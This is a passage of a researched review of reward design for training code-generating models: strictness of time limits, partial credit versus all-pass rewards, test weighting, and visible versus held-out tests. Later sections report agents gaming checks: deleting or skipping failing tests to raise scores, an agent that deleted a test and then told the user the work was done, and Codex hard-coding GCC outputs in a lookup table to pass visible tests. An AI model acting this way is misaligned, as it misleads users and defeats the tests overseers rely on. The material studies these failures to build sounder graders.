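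Zheng and colleagues conclude that each model is more willing to abandon a failing approach when the switch is in the direction its reward favoured. Two hand-picked problems can't establish this, but it would explain the flat solve rate. Strict training gains problems like the palindromes but loses problems like the falling bars. On other problems, it only changes how the model fails. Of the hard problems on which the model trained with $k = 2$ ran out of time or memory, the strictly trained model gave wrong answers to 43.7%.

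The falling-bars problem also suggests that LiveCodeBench's tests may be too weak. A legal input could have 200,000 one-cell bars in the top row of a grid 200,000 rows high. Moving them down one row at a time would take about 40 billion moves, so the simulation could hardly have passed such a test. Since it passed, LiveCodeBench probably doesn't include one. If so, the simulation's passes are false positives, and the benchmark understates the gains from strict training.

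The length of an input is only a rough guide to how much work it causes, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The palindrome problem shows why this is a weakness in the reward. Its largest input is a pair of numbers such as "100000 9", which has eight characters, so even the loosest reward would include it.

### Slow programs with hidden bugs

A program that times out may also have a bug that would produce a wrong answer if the program finished. Strict training might make such programs fast enough to finish, which would increase the number of wrong answers even though the model had become no worse at finding correct methods.

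To check this, Zheng and colleagues reran the programs that had exceeded a limit, giving them 100 times as long to finish. Between 16% and 40% passed every test, depending on the setting and the reward, which confirms that they were correct but slow. Up to 11% gave wrong answers, and another 5% to 14% ran out of memory, which the shorter limit had hidden. Roughly half still didn't finish. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the code of the unresolved programs and decide whether each was correct. They reviewed by hand the cases where its repeated answers disagreed.

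Between 5% and 32% of the resource-limit failures turned out to be correctness failures. In pure reasoning, resource-limit failures fell from 153 with the loosest reward to 104 with the strictest. Excluding the correctness failures, they fell from about 126 to 83, so hidden bugs don't account for the trade-off.

The evidence is weaker for tool use. Tests confirmed programs as correct but slow only when they passed with more time. From the loosest to the strictest reward, the number of these programs fell from about 57 to 36 in pure reasoning and from 37 to 19 in agentic coding, but barely changed in tool use, from 31 to 32. The claim that strict tests reduced correct but slow programs in tool use therefore rests on the language model's reading of the code.

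### Mixing the weights

Because the models started from the same weights, Zheng and colleagues could mix a loosely trained one with a strictly trained one, weight by weight:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the loosely trained model, 1 gives the strictly trained one, and 0.5 gives the average. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 (interpolation), the models' failures shifted smoothly from slow programs to wrong ones. Two training runs therefore reproduced the trade-off that had otherwise taken six.

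Values outside that range extrapolate beyond the two trained models. Above 1, time and memory failures fell further and wrong answers rose further. In tool use, the solve rate on hard problems stayed nearly flat for values from −0.5 to 1.5. It dropped beyond those values, mostly because the model ran out of tokens before producing code the grader could read.

The researchers also measured whether extrapolation makes correct programs faster. They compared the strictly trained model with the mixture at $\alpha = 2$ on 141 medium and hard problems that both solved, timing each program on the five largest tests. The mixture's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27). They were 1.30 times as fast on problems where the strictly trained model's program took more than a second.

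These gains are small next to the 10,000-fold gap between the two methods in the opening example. Either few programs changed their basic method or the tests were too small to show the full benefit. The comparison also leaves out every problem that only one of the models solved, so it would not show an increase in wrong answers. That increase could be substantial at $\alpha = 2$, which is beyond the range where the solve rate stayed flat.

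Mixing may be more useful for producing variety. On 47.2% of the hard problems, some mixtures succeeded and others failed. Splitting 250 attempts per problem across five mixtures raised the share of problems solved at least once by 3.3% compared with the best single model. The researchers chose those five mixtures on the same problems they used for scoring, which inflates the gain.

### Faster code without a loss of correctness

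Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, report a partly contrary result from training. They wrote large tests for CodeContests problems, kept only inputs on which human solutions agreed, and judged speed against the human running times. The table shows the share of attempts that were correct with no time limit and the share that were also faster than half of the human solutions.

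| Training reward | Qwen 7B: correct | Qwen 7B: correct and fast | CWM 32B: correct | CWM 32B: correct and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 69.8% | 30.7% |
| More tests of correctness | 46.7% | 19.8% | 71.5% | 35.5% |
| The same, plus large tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 71.5% | 35.6% |
| The same, plus a speed ranking in the top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 70.2% | 50.4% |

Adding large tests to an all-pass reward had almost no effect on speed in these runs. Programs got faster when the reward required them to rank among the fastest 30% of human solutions on average over the large tests. Correctness stayed within about a point of the runs without the ranking requirement, which is roughly how much repeated runs varied, and it didn't drop noticeably on the hard problems in the set.

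On LiveCodeBench, however, the same CWM model solved 53.9% of problems, compared with 56.4% after standard training. Its typical correct program was still faster in 83% of comparisons. Chambon and colleagues suggest that LiveCodeBench's hard problems are much harder than those in their own set, which fits a trade-off between speed and correctness that appears near the limit of a model's ability. But the benchmark has too few problems to show that the 2.5-point drop is real, and adding correctness tests without any speed ranking had already lowered the score to 55.3%.

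The two projects share several researchers and use the same families of starting models, so neither is an independent check on the other. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) provides separate evidence. During reinforcement learning, inputs that better distinguished fast methods from slow ones led to faster programs, possibly with some loss of correctness. No outside group has yet repeated the comparison of nested rewards.

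### When a time limit is too tight

A tight time limit isn't harmful in itself. When Chambon and colleagues cut a fixed limit from 2 seconds to 0.5, the share of the Qwen model's attempts that were both correct and fast rose from 22.1% to 29.4%, and correctness didn't fall. Correctness was lower when they set a separate limit for each test, based on how long human solutions took. After 5,000 training steps, 31.0% to 35.5% of attempts were correct, compared with 42.9% in a similar run without such limits. The researchers stopped the runs with per-test limits early because so many groups of attempts failed completely, which left the model nothing to learn from in those groups.

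Time limits close to a good solution's running time also produce false negatives when the timing is inaccurate. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, and a program's position among the human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. With a strict limit, the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next because the machine was busy, so they moved the timing to isolated machines. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by running programs on a simulated processor, which always gives the same time for the same program.

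In that project, the model rewrites an existing program to make it faster. The reward is the original's running time divided by the new program's, measured on the largest test. It is zero if the new program fails any test or takes more than three times as long as the original. The model can safely get a reward of 1 by copying the original unchanged. Risky rewrites have to succeed often enough to average more than 1, so this reward can also teach a model to be too cautious.

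When Chambon and colleagues rewarded only speed, the share of correct programs fell to zero. Adding a separate speed bonus to the correctness reward lowered the Qwen model's correctness to between 35.8% and 42.2%, because fast programs could receive some reward even when they were wrong.

### An order for the tests

The trade-off suggests a curriculum that starts with small tests and adds larger ones later. If a model almost never writes a program that is both fast and correct, nearly every attempt fails the full suite and GRPO gets almost no training signal. Small tests would provide a signal by rewarding programs that are correct but slow, though the model may then learn to rely on brute force. In the experiments with nested rewards, the six models were still alike after 400 steps and had clearly diverged by step 3,600, so switching to larger tests early would leave the model with less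 of that habit to unlearn.

None of these projects tested such a schedule. The closest experiment gave a program one-sixth of the full reward for each input-size level it passed, which is the same as averaging the six rewards. The resulting models showed the same trade-off as before. This experiment combined all the levels at once instead of introducing them in order, but its result gives some reason to doubt that rearranging the same verdicts would be enough.

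Telling the model what went wrong was more promising. Zheng and colleagues added training examples that contained a failed program and a summary of its failures, such as wrong answers or timeouts. This reduced both kinds of failure for the 32-billion-parameter model in pure reasoning. That model solved 62.6% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.2% for a model that got as many extra attempts without the information. The gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent.

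A trainer could also set the strictness separately for each problem. The full suite has little downside on problems where the model already writes some fast and correct programs, so the trainer could start with small tests only on problems where the model writes none. This follows from where the trade-off appeared, but it remains untested.

### Speed outside contests

Ordinary software rarely comes with a stated maximum input and a time limit, so a trainer needs another standard. *RLPF* (2026) uses an expert's program for systems code, the low-level software on which other programs run. The reward for a failed program depends on how far it gets, such as whether it compiles, while a correct program gets a higher reward the closer it comes to the expert's speed. With this reward, the share of a Qwen model's programs that ran correctly rose from 11.1% to 54.6%, and a score for relative efficiency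 from 8.1% to 38.6%.

Most of that gain may come from the model writing more programs that work. If the efficiency score counts failed programs as zero, working programs averaged about 73% before training and 71% afterwards. Still, *RLPF* reports that the combined reward was more reliable than rewarding correctness or running time alone.

Existing models still have plenty of room to improve at making code faster. Chambon and colleagues cite SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which agents try to speed up real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speed-up that experts achieved.

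## Should the reward be the share of tests passed, or all of them?

Zheng and colleagues' reward of one-sixth for each level of input size was a form of partial credit. Trainers favour partial credit mainly because the all-pass reward is sparse. On a hard problem, every attempt in a group may fail at least one test, and the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are identical. The pass-share reward still distinguishes an attempt that passes nine tests from one that passes two. However, it weights each behaviour by the number of tests that happen to cover it.

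### Eight easy tests and two hard ones

Suppose a task has eight easy tests and two hard ones. A stub that handles only the trivial cases passes all eight easy tests. Another attempt passes both hard tests but fails three easy ones.

| Reward | Stub | Attempt at the hard part |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass | 0 | 0 |
| Pass-share | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Easy and hard groups weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.81 |

GRPO magnifies the small gap in the second row. If a group of four contains two programs of each kind, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so each stub gets an advantage of +1 and each of the other programs gets −1. The advantages would be the same if the stubs had passed every test and the others had passed none.

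Duplicated tests change the scores without changing the task. If the suite had ten near-identical versions of each easy test, the stub would score 80 out of 82, or 98%, and the other attempt 52 out of 82, or 63%. If it had four versions of each hard test and one of each easy test, the scores would be 50% and 81%, the same as with equal weights. Whoever writes the tests therefore sets the weights, usually without meaning to. Tests that tend to fail together have the same effect even if they aren't copies, as when fifty tests all depend on one function that reads the input.

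Each reward is robust to a flaw in the test suite that distorts the other. Duplicating a test can change the share of tests a program passes, but not whether it passes them all. A faulty test can make a correct program lose the all-pass reward, but in a suite of ten it lowers the program's pass-share reward by only a tenth.

Equal weights aren't necessarily right either. The attempt at the hard part breaks three easy cases. It may need one small repair, or its method may be incompatible with those cases. The number of tests it passes doesn't show which is true.

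### A faster start without a better finish

The most careful comparison on short programs is *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. The researchers trained three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, an interview-practice site, changing only the reward. They repeated one comparison with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The scores below are averages over 403 held-out problems, and pass@16 is the share solved at least once in 16 attempts.

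| Model and method | Pass@1: all-pass | Pass@1: pass-share | Pass@16: all-pass | Pass@16: pass-share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| The same model, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With the DeepSeek model and GRPO, the pass-share reward gave a clear early lead that disappeared as training went on. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, perhaps because RLOO doesn't magnify small differences between partly correct programs. The pass@1 results are close except for Qwen3-4B, but the all-pass reward gave a higher pass@16 in all four comparisons, by about two points. The table has no error bars, so the agreement across the four comparisons is better evidence than any single gap.

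As a compromise, the researchers used the pass-share reward for the first 256 of 768 steps and the all-pass reward for the rest. This gave 40.6% at pass@1 and 57.8% at pass@16, almost exactly the same as using the all-pass reward from the start.

Partial credit did supply more information. In groups whose rewards differed, 47.2% of programs scored between 0 and 1. But according to the researchers, a program that passes more tests is often no closer to being correct. A brute-force program can pass most tests with a method that can't be refined into a correct solution, while a sound method with one small error may fail nearly all of them. When no program in a group passes every test, the updates from partly correct programs push the model in different directions and tend to cancel out. This is the clearest argument against partial credit, although it concerns training that compares programs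 within a group and may not hold for methods that learn a separate estimate of a program's value.

Trainers can also reward things other than passing tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tried rewards for format, valid syntax and static checks, which inspect code without running it. Some combinations mainly made the output longer without making it more accurate. On a hard set of training problems, though, rewarding static checks alone led to a score of 67.1 on HumanEval, compared with 53.9 for rewarding correct behaviour alone. The difference on LiveCodeBench was much smaller (15.5 against 14.9).

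### Giving hard tests more weight

If easy tests dominate the score, a trainer can make each hard test count for more. *MiMo* (2025), a report on a model from Xiaomi, borrows the idea from the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for groups of tests. It sorts tests into difficulty levels by how often programs pass them. Under its strict scheme, a program earns a level's points only by passing every test at that level and all easier ones. This prevents a program from earning points for scattered passes, but in the ten-test example, the stub would earn the points for the easy level and the other attempt would earn nothing.

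*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward* tested a simpler version inspired by MiMo, in which each test has a fixed weight based on its difficulty. The DeepSeek model reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16, no better than with unweighted tests.

One reason may be that weighting each test doesn't control how much a group of tests counts. If a hard test counts three times as much as an easy one, the attempt at the hard part beats the stub 11 points to 8. With ten versions of each easy test, the attempt loses 56 to 80. *Beyond Binary* (2026), from China Telecom's AI institute, calls this cardinality bias. Its method, VeRPO, recalculates the weights during training, corrects them for how many tests have similar difficulty, and combines the result with a reward based on the whole suite.

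Weighting tests by difficulty also carries a risk, because a test may have a low pass rate when the test itself is flawed. For example, a test that requires an unstated function name would gain weight because nearly every correct program fails it. A program that passed it by luck or by a shortcut would then get a large bonus.

### Partial credit on software projects

The imbalance is worse in tasks built from software projects, where most tests check that existing features still work. Suppose a task has 95 tests of this kind and five for the requested change. An agent that edits nothing scores 95%, while one that makes the whole change but breaks six existing tests scores 94%. Rewarding the share of tests passed therefore discourages the agent from editing anything.

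*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests in R2E-Gym, a training set of such tasks, and found all of these problems. Tests of existing features far outnumbered the others in most tasks, and nearly every attempt passed most of the tests. About 43% of the tests came from templates that run one check on many inputs. Most templates produced only a few tests, but a few produced very many, so a handful of behaviours could dominate a task's score.

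Their method works out new weights at every training step:

1. It runs every patch in the group on every test.
2. It merges tests that exactly the same patches pass, and patches that pass exactly the same tests.
3. It weights each group of tests by the share of patch groups that fail it, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, if $d_g$ is the share of patch groups that fail test group $g$, its weight is

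$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

A patch's reward is the total weight of the test groups it passes. Duplicate tests add nothing because they fall into the same group, and tests that every patch passes get a weight of zero. If a later patch breaks one of those tests, the test regains some weight.

Applied to only the stub and the other attempt, this method gives a tie. The five easy tests that both pass get zero weight, and the three that only the stub passes together weigh as much as the two hard ones, so both programs score 0.5. Now suppose the group includes a third program that fails the hard tests and one of the five easy tests. Two of the three programs now fail the hard tests, so those tests together get a weight of 0.5. The three tests that only the attempt at the hard part fails together get 0.25, and the easy test that only the third program fails also gets 0.25. The attempt at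 the hard part scores 0.75, the stub 0.5 and the third program 0.25. The weights depend on which mistakes the model is currently making.

The method also gives credit for steps within an attempt. When an agent runs its own tests, the trainer saves the code at that point and scores it on the hidden tests. If the agent later makes the code worse, the earlier steps still get credit.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with each reward and measured pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified and on the 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. "Balanced pass-share" in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of existing-feature tests passed and the share of new-behaviour tests passed. This mean is zero if the agent does nothing.

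| Reward | Verified | Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00% | 12.17% |
| All-pass | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| Balanced pass-share | 34.45% | 16.92% |
| Balanced pass-share, with credit for earlier versions | 35.55% | 19.36% |
| VeRPO | 34.45% | 19.50% |
| CodeLift | 38.30% | 20.16% |

The table omits the plain pass-share reward because its performance collapsed early in training and the researchers stopped evaluating it at step 50. Fixed difficulty weights also led to a clear drop. On Verified, CodeLift beat the other reward that gave credit for earlier versions by 2.75 points, which suggests the test weights themselves helped. On Pro, its lead over VeRPO was less than two tasks.

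This is the strongest evidence here in favour of partial credit, but Xu and colleagues invented the method and adapted the rival rewards themselves. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the benchmark tasks, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Auditors also found faulty tests in both benchmarks. Even so, the collapse of the plain pass share is too large for benchmark noise to explain, and the imbalance between old and new tests is a plausible cause.

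### RobustTests

Most of these experiments keep the tests fixed and change the reward. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, changed the tests and the reward separately, so their effects can be compared. Their method, RobustTests, starts from about 3,300 CodeContests+ problems that Qwen3-32B solved in some but not all of its ten attempts.

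A language model first writes faulty programs for each problem. The system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, since a program that fails everything is too easy to catch. If several programs pass and fail the same tests, it keeps one. The system then gives the model batches of these programs, and the model writes tests that at least one of them should fail. As in CodeContests+, a validator checks the inputs and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The system drops any test that catches none of the faulty programs.

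Many of the remaining tests catch the same mistakes. To reduce this overlap, the system gives each test a row of zeros and ones showing which faulty programs it catches. It then groups tests with similar rows and takes tests from each group in turn. The grouping resembles CodeLift's, but it happens before training and uses a fixed collection of faulty programs instead of the model's latest attempts.

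The reward for a program that passes $k$ of $n$ tests is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{if } k = n \\ -0.1 & \text{if } k = 0 \\ 0.1 \times k/n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Partial success thus earns less than 0.1, while a full pass earns at least one point more than any other result. The stub would get 0.08 and the other attempt 0.07. This difference hardly matters if the group also contains a correct program, but if it contains only stubs and attempts at the hard part, GRPO restores the gap to full size when it divides by the standard deviation. That may explain why changing the factor of 0.1 to values between 0.05 and 0.20 made little difference, while setting it to zero clearly lowered performance.

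The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 40 tests per problem. The table gives LiveCodeBench scores.

| Tests | All-pass reward | Reward with partial credit | Gain from partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 | +0.89 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 | +1.19 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 | +0.55 |

Replacing the tests added 2.43 points under the all-pass reward and 2.09 with partial credit, so better tests accounted for most of the total gain of 2.98. Two changes to the tests, writing new ones from faulty programs and choosing a varied selection, each raised the score by about 1.5 points when used alone. Together they raised it by 2.43 points, less than the sum, presumably because both help catch the same wrong programs.

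Partial credit helped most without the validator, when more tests were faulty. This fits the idea that partial credit protects correct programs from bad tests. The validator rejected about 30% of roughly 200 raw tests per problem, and the researchers manually inspected the tests it accepted and found about 10% still invalid, which also fits this idea. But the gains from partial credit differ by only 0.64 points between settings, and the paper gives one score per setting.

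Zhang and colleagues also compared their tests with four other sets, all used with the all-pass reward. Training on HardTests, CodeContests+ and tests that a language model wrote directly gave scores between 65.25 and 65.75, and CodeContests-O gave 66.21. With the same reward, Zhang and colleagues' tests gave 67.84, which is 1.63 points higher than CodeContests-O. They also propose an entropy-based diversity score for judging a test set before training, which takes little compute. Sets with higher diversity scores gave better models, but with so few sets compared this could be a coincidence.

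### Keeping the all-pass reward and changing the attempts

Rewards can also be made less sparse without partial credit. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim for groups in which half the attempts succeed, the rate at which the factor in Bay and Yearick's formula is largest. The "pass rate" in their title, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, is the share of attempts that succeed, not the share of tests that one attempt passes.

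The method moves groups of mostly failed or mostly successful attempts towards an even split. If one or two of eight attempts succeed, the trainer replays the opening steps of a successful one and lets the model continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the opening steps of a failed one, so the model has to recover from a bad start. The model learns only from the steps it adds, and a controller adjusts the length of the replayed part to keep the success rate near 50%.

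On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-14B reached the ordinary method's best level after 170 steps instead of 300, in about half the time, and its peak score rose from 27.4% to 29.5%. Each score averages eight evaluations of a single training run. The method discards groups in which every attempt fails, so it can't help with tasks the model never solves, where partial credit is most tempting. It also depends on accurate verdicts. If the only success in a group came from a shortcut, the trainer would replay the start of that shortcut as an example of a good opening.

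### Which tests count

To calculate the share of tests passed, we also have to choose a denominator. Suppose a project declares 1,000 tests, of which 900 pass, 60 fail and 40 are marked to be skipped.

| Denominator | Score |
|---|---|
| All declared tests | 900/1,000 = 90% |
| Tests that ran | 900/960 = 93.75% |
| Tests that neither failed nor were skipped | 900/900 = 100% |

An agent that can edit the tests can bring about the last rule, even though nobody would choose it openly. If the score ignores skipped tests, marking the 60 failures as skipped raises it from 93.75% to 100%, the same gain as fixing all 60. Deleting them has the same effect. A crash can also do this by accident, because a run that stops after 300 passes and no failures scores 100% if the grader counts only the results it received.

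Removing tests can also earn an all-pass reward if the reward only checks that no test failed. A suite meets that condition once its failing tests are gone, and even an empty suite meets it. Requiring every test on a given list to pass prevents this.

The trainer has to fix that list before the agent starts and keep it where the agent can't change it. One way to make the list is to run the suite on a reference solution and record the names of the tests that pass. After the agent finishes, the grader looks up each name and counts anything other than a pass as a failure, including a test that is missing, skipped or cut off by a crash. Legitimate skips don't count against the agent, because a test that needs Windows, for example, never passes on a Linux machine and so never enters the list.

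The list protects only the tests' names, so an agent could keep a name and remove the check inside the test. To prevent this, the grader should also restore the original test files and run them in an environment the agent hasn't touched. If the grader parses its logs incorrectly, as Yu and colleagues found on SWE-bench, counting missing results as failures makes the error a false negative. That is better than a false positive, because people look for the cause when a correct program fails but rarely investigate an undeserved pass.

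### Deleted tests in real sessions

Agents do remove tests in ordinary use, when they are not being trained and can see the tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case from a study by Transluce, an AI research organisation. A user asked an agent to update integration tests, which check that a project's parts work together. When one test kept failing, the agent deleted it. The agent acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary to the user it ticked off the integration tests as converted.

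Transluce's August 2026 study covers 8,600 sessions, some from the organisation's own work and the rest from a public collection. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), that collection comes from developers who chose to publish their logs, and these early adopters may not represent other users. Claude Opus 5 judged each session for two behaviours. "Overselling" means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the work without permission. A case was severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant.

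| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The study doesn't give a rate for test deletion alone. The deleted test appears as an example of overselling because the summary was misleading. Deleting or weakening a failing test also counts as monitor evasion, but that category includes skipping a required review, switching off the checks that run before code is saved, and merging past a project's protections, so the rate for deletion alone could be far below 14.7%.

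According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules for an agent to break. The judge had only the transcripts, which often didn't show how much a skipped test mattered. Agents often claimed that failing tests were unrelated to their changes but seldom checked.

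Deleting a test is sometimes right, such as when a user asks to remove the feature it covers. A fixed list of tests would count that deletion as a failure, so a person has to approve changes to the list.

### Averaging over tests or over tasks

A benchmark that reports the share of tests passed on each task also has to combine those shares across tasks. Suppose one task has 90 tests, another has 10, and two systems attempt both.

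| | Large task | Small task | Average over tests | Average over tasks | Tasks fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| System B | 60 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 70% | 83% | 1 of 2 |

System A leads by 20 points if every test counts equally, and System B leads by 33 points if every task counts equally. They tie if a task counts only when all its tests pass. Averaging over tests favours the system that does well on tasks with large suites, even if those suites are large only because someone generated many similar inputs. Averaging over tasks removes that advantage, but each test in the small task then counts nine times as much as one in the large task, so a faulty test in the small task distorts the score more.

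The choice matters less in GRPO training, because the trainer compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. A task with 90 tests doesn't get more weight than one with 10, although duplicate tests within a task still distort its scores. If a benchmark publishes the number of tests passed on each task, readers can calculate all three results. A ranking that holds under only one of them depends as much on the sizes of the test suites as on the systems.

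## Do more visible tests stop an agent from building only to the tests?

Changing how passes are counted cannot make up for behaviour that no test checks. An agent that runs visible tests while it works can keep editing until they all pass, then stop with the untested behaviour missing or broken. The model is not being trained at this stage, so a weak suite harms only the program the agent is writing. The obvious remedy is to show the agent more tests.

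### Repair tools before language models

Researchers ran into this problem a decade ago in automated program repair. The repair tools they studied take a program with at least one failing test, try many small edits, and accept any patch that passes the whole suite. GenProg, one of the best known, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, then recombines the edits that pass more tests.

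Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), ran GenProg and a similar repair tool on 998 buggy versions of six short student programs. Each program had two test suites, one written by the course instructor from the assignment and one generated by a tool from a reference solution. The researchers gave the repair tools the instructor's tests and held out the generated ones to judge the patches. The median patch passed every visible test but only 75% of the held-out ones. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was more likely to break held-out behaviour than to fix it. The students' own repairs had the same problem, and the tools did no worse than the students.

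Patches improved as the tools got more of the instructor's suite, from a quarter up to all of it, but not by much. A full suite had only six to nine tests, so this is weak evidence about suites of hundreds. The origin of the tests mattered more. When Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, the patches did much worse on the held-out tests, though the swap also changed which tests were held out.

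Results were worse on larger programs. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, inspected the patches and found correct patches for only two defects. Many of the other patches gave wrong output even on the original tests, because some tests checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on those tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. In libtiff, an image library, a safety check sometimes raised a false alarm, which one test exposed. No test covered a case where the alarm was correct, so a patch that removed the check passed the suite but reopened a security hole.

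Qi and colleagues then repaired the oracles, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests against those, it produced none. The better tests blocked wrong patches but didn't lead to correct ones, and one likely reason is that GenProg could rarely express a correct patch. A later tool could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could do so for only three of those 20. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for 224 Java bugs, where adding generated tests changed the patches but was not effective at making incorrect ones correct.

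A language model can write almost any program, so it isn't limited to GenProg's narrow range of edits. It may still be unable to find a design that passes all the tests at once.

### Features that work only one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks to measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. The tasks range from a 1,500-line JSON parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. For each one, the agent gets a written specification, starter code and visible tests (59 on average) that each exercise one feature. The held-out tests (93 on average) combine those features. In the SQL database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a single held-out query may do all three. A reference program passes both suites, and the specification states that users will combine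 features.

The measure is the difference between the two pass rates for a program $c$:

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{held-out}}(c)$$

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent, OpenCode, with several other models. Nearly all of them came close to a full score on the visible tests, so strong and weak models differed mainly in their held-out scores. Models with lower marks on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest had some gap.

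The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. The gap's 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21).

Sparse test suites may cause some of this growth. The tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines. The tasks over 25,000 lines average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or about 1.2 per thousand. Larger tasks therefore have far fewer tests per line as well as more code, and the trend doesn't show how much each contributes. If sparse testing were the main cause, showing the agent more tests should close the gap.

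### Adding tests of combined features

Zhao and colleagues tested this with three versions of the visible suite. They gave the agent either the usual single-feature tests, those tests plus some that combine features, or a fuller set with combinations about as hard as the held-out ones. The held-out suite stayed the same.

On the SQL database, adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9. Agents often wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, with no shared record of which columns a query could use, so the grouping code couldn't find a column that came from a join. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A visible test that joins and groups in one query exposes the fault, and an agent that understands databases can then fix it.

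The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler but barely moved on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues think the agent struggled on the compiler to satisfy more tests at once in code whose parts depend closely on each other. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the signal, and can make the results worse when the combinations are hard to get right. GenProg, as rerun by Qi and colleagues, is an extreme case of a tool that lacked the ability.

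The SQL result is imprecise because the task has only 11 held-out tests, so a change of 26 points is equivalent to about three tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores is also hard to interpret when the visible suite changes. Harder visible tests may lower the visible score, which shrinks the gap even if the program is no better. For the C compiler, the held-out score must have fallen by at least 25 points unless the visible score rose. Comparing held-out scores directly would show more clearly whether the extra tests helped.

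### The compiler that looked up its answers

Each agent in SpecBench works inside an outer search loop that decides which version of the program to develop next. The Linear method keeps refining the latest version. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE explores several branches and builds on whichever version has scored best so far.

In one AIDE run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. It also ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program computes a fingerprint of its input, finds the matching entry, and produces a program that prints the stored output, without compiling the input.

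| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE discarded the genuine compiler because the table had a higher visible score. More visible tests wouldn't have prevented this, since Codex could have added their outputs to the table too. Choosing the final version by a few tests hidden from the agent would have kept the genuine compiler.

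No search method reliably reduced the gap. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three methods. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Longer searches didn't remove the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse. Zhao and colleagues work for Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, so they have an interest in this comparison, but their results don't favor AIDE.

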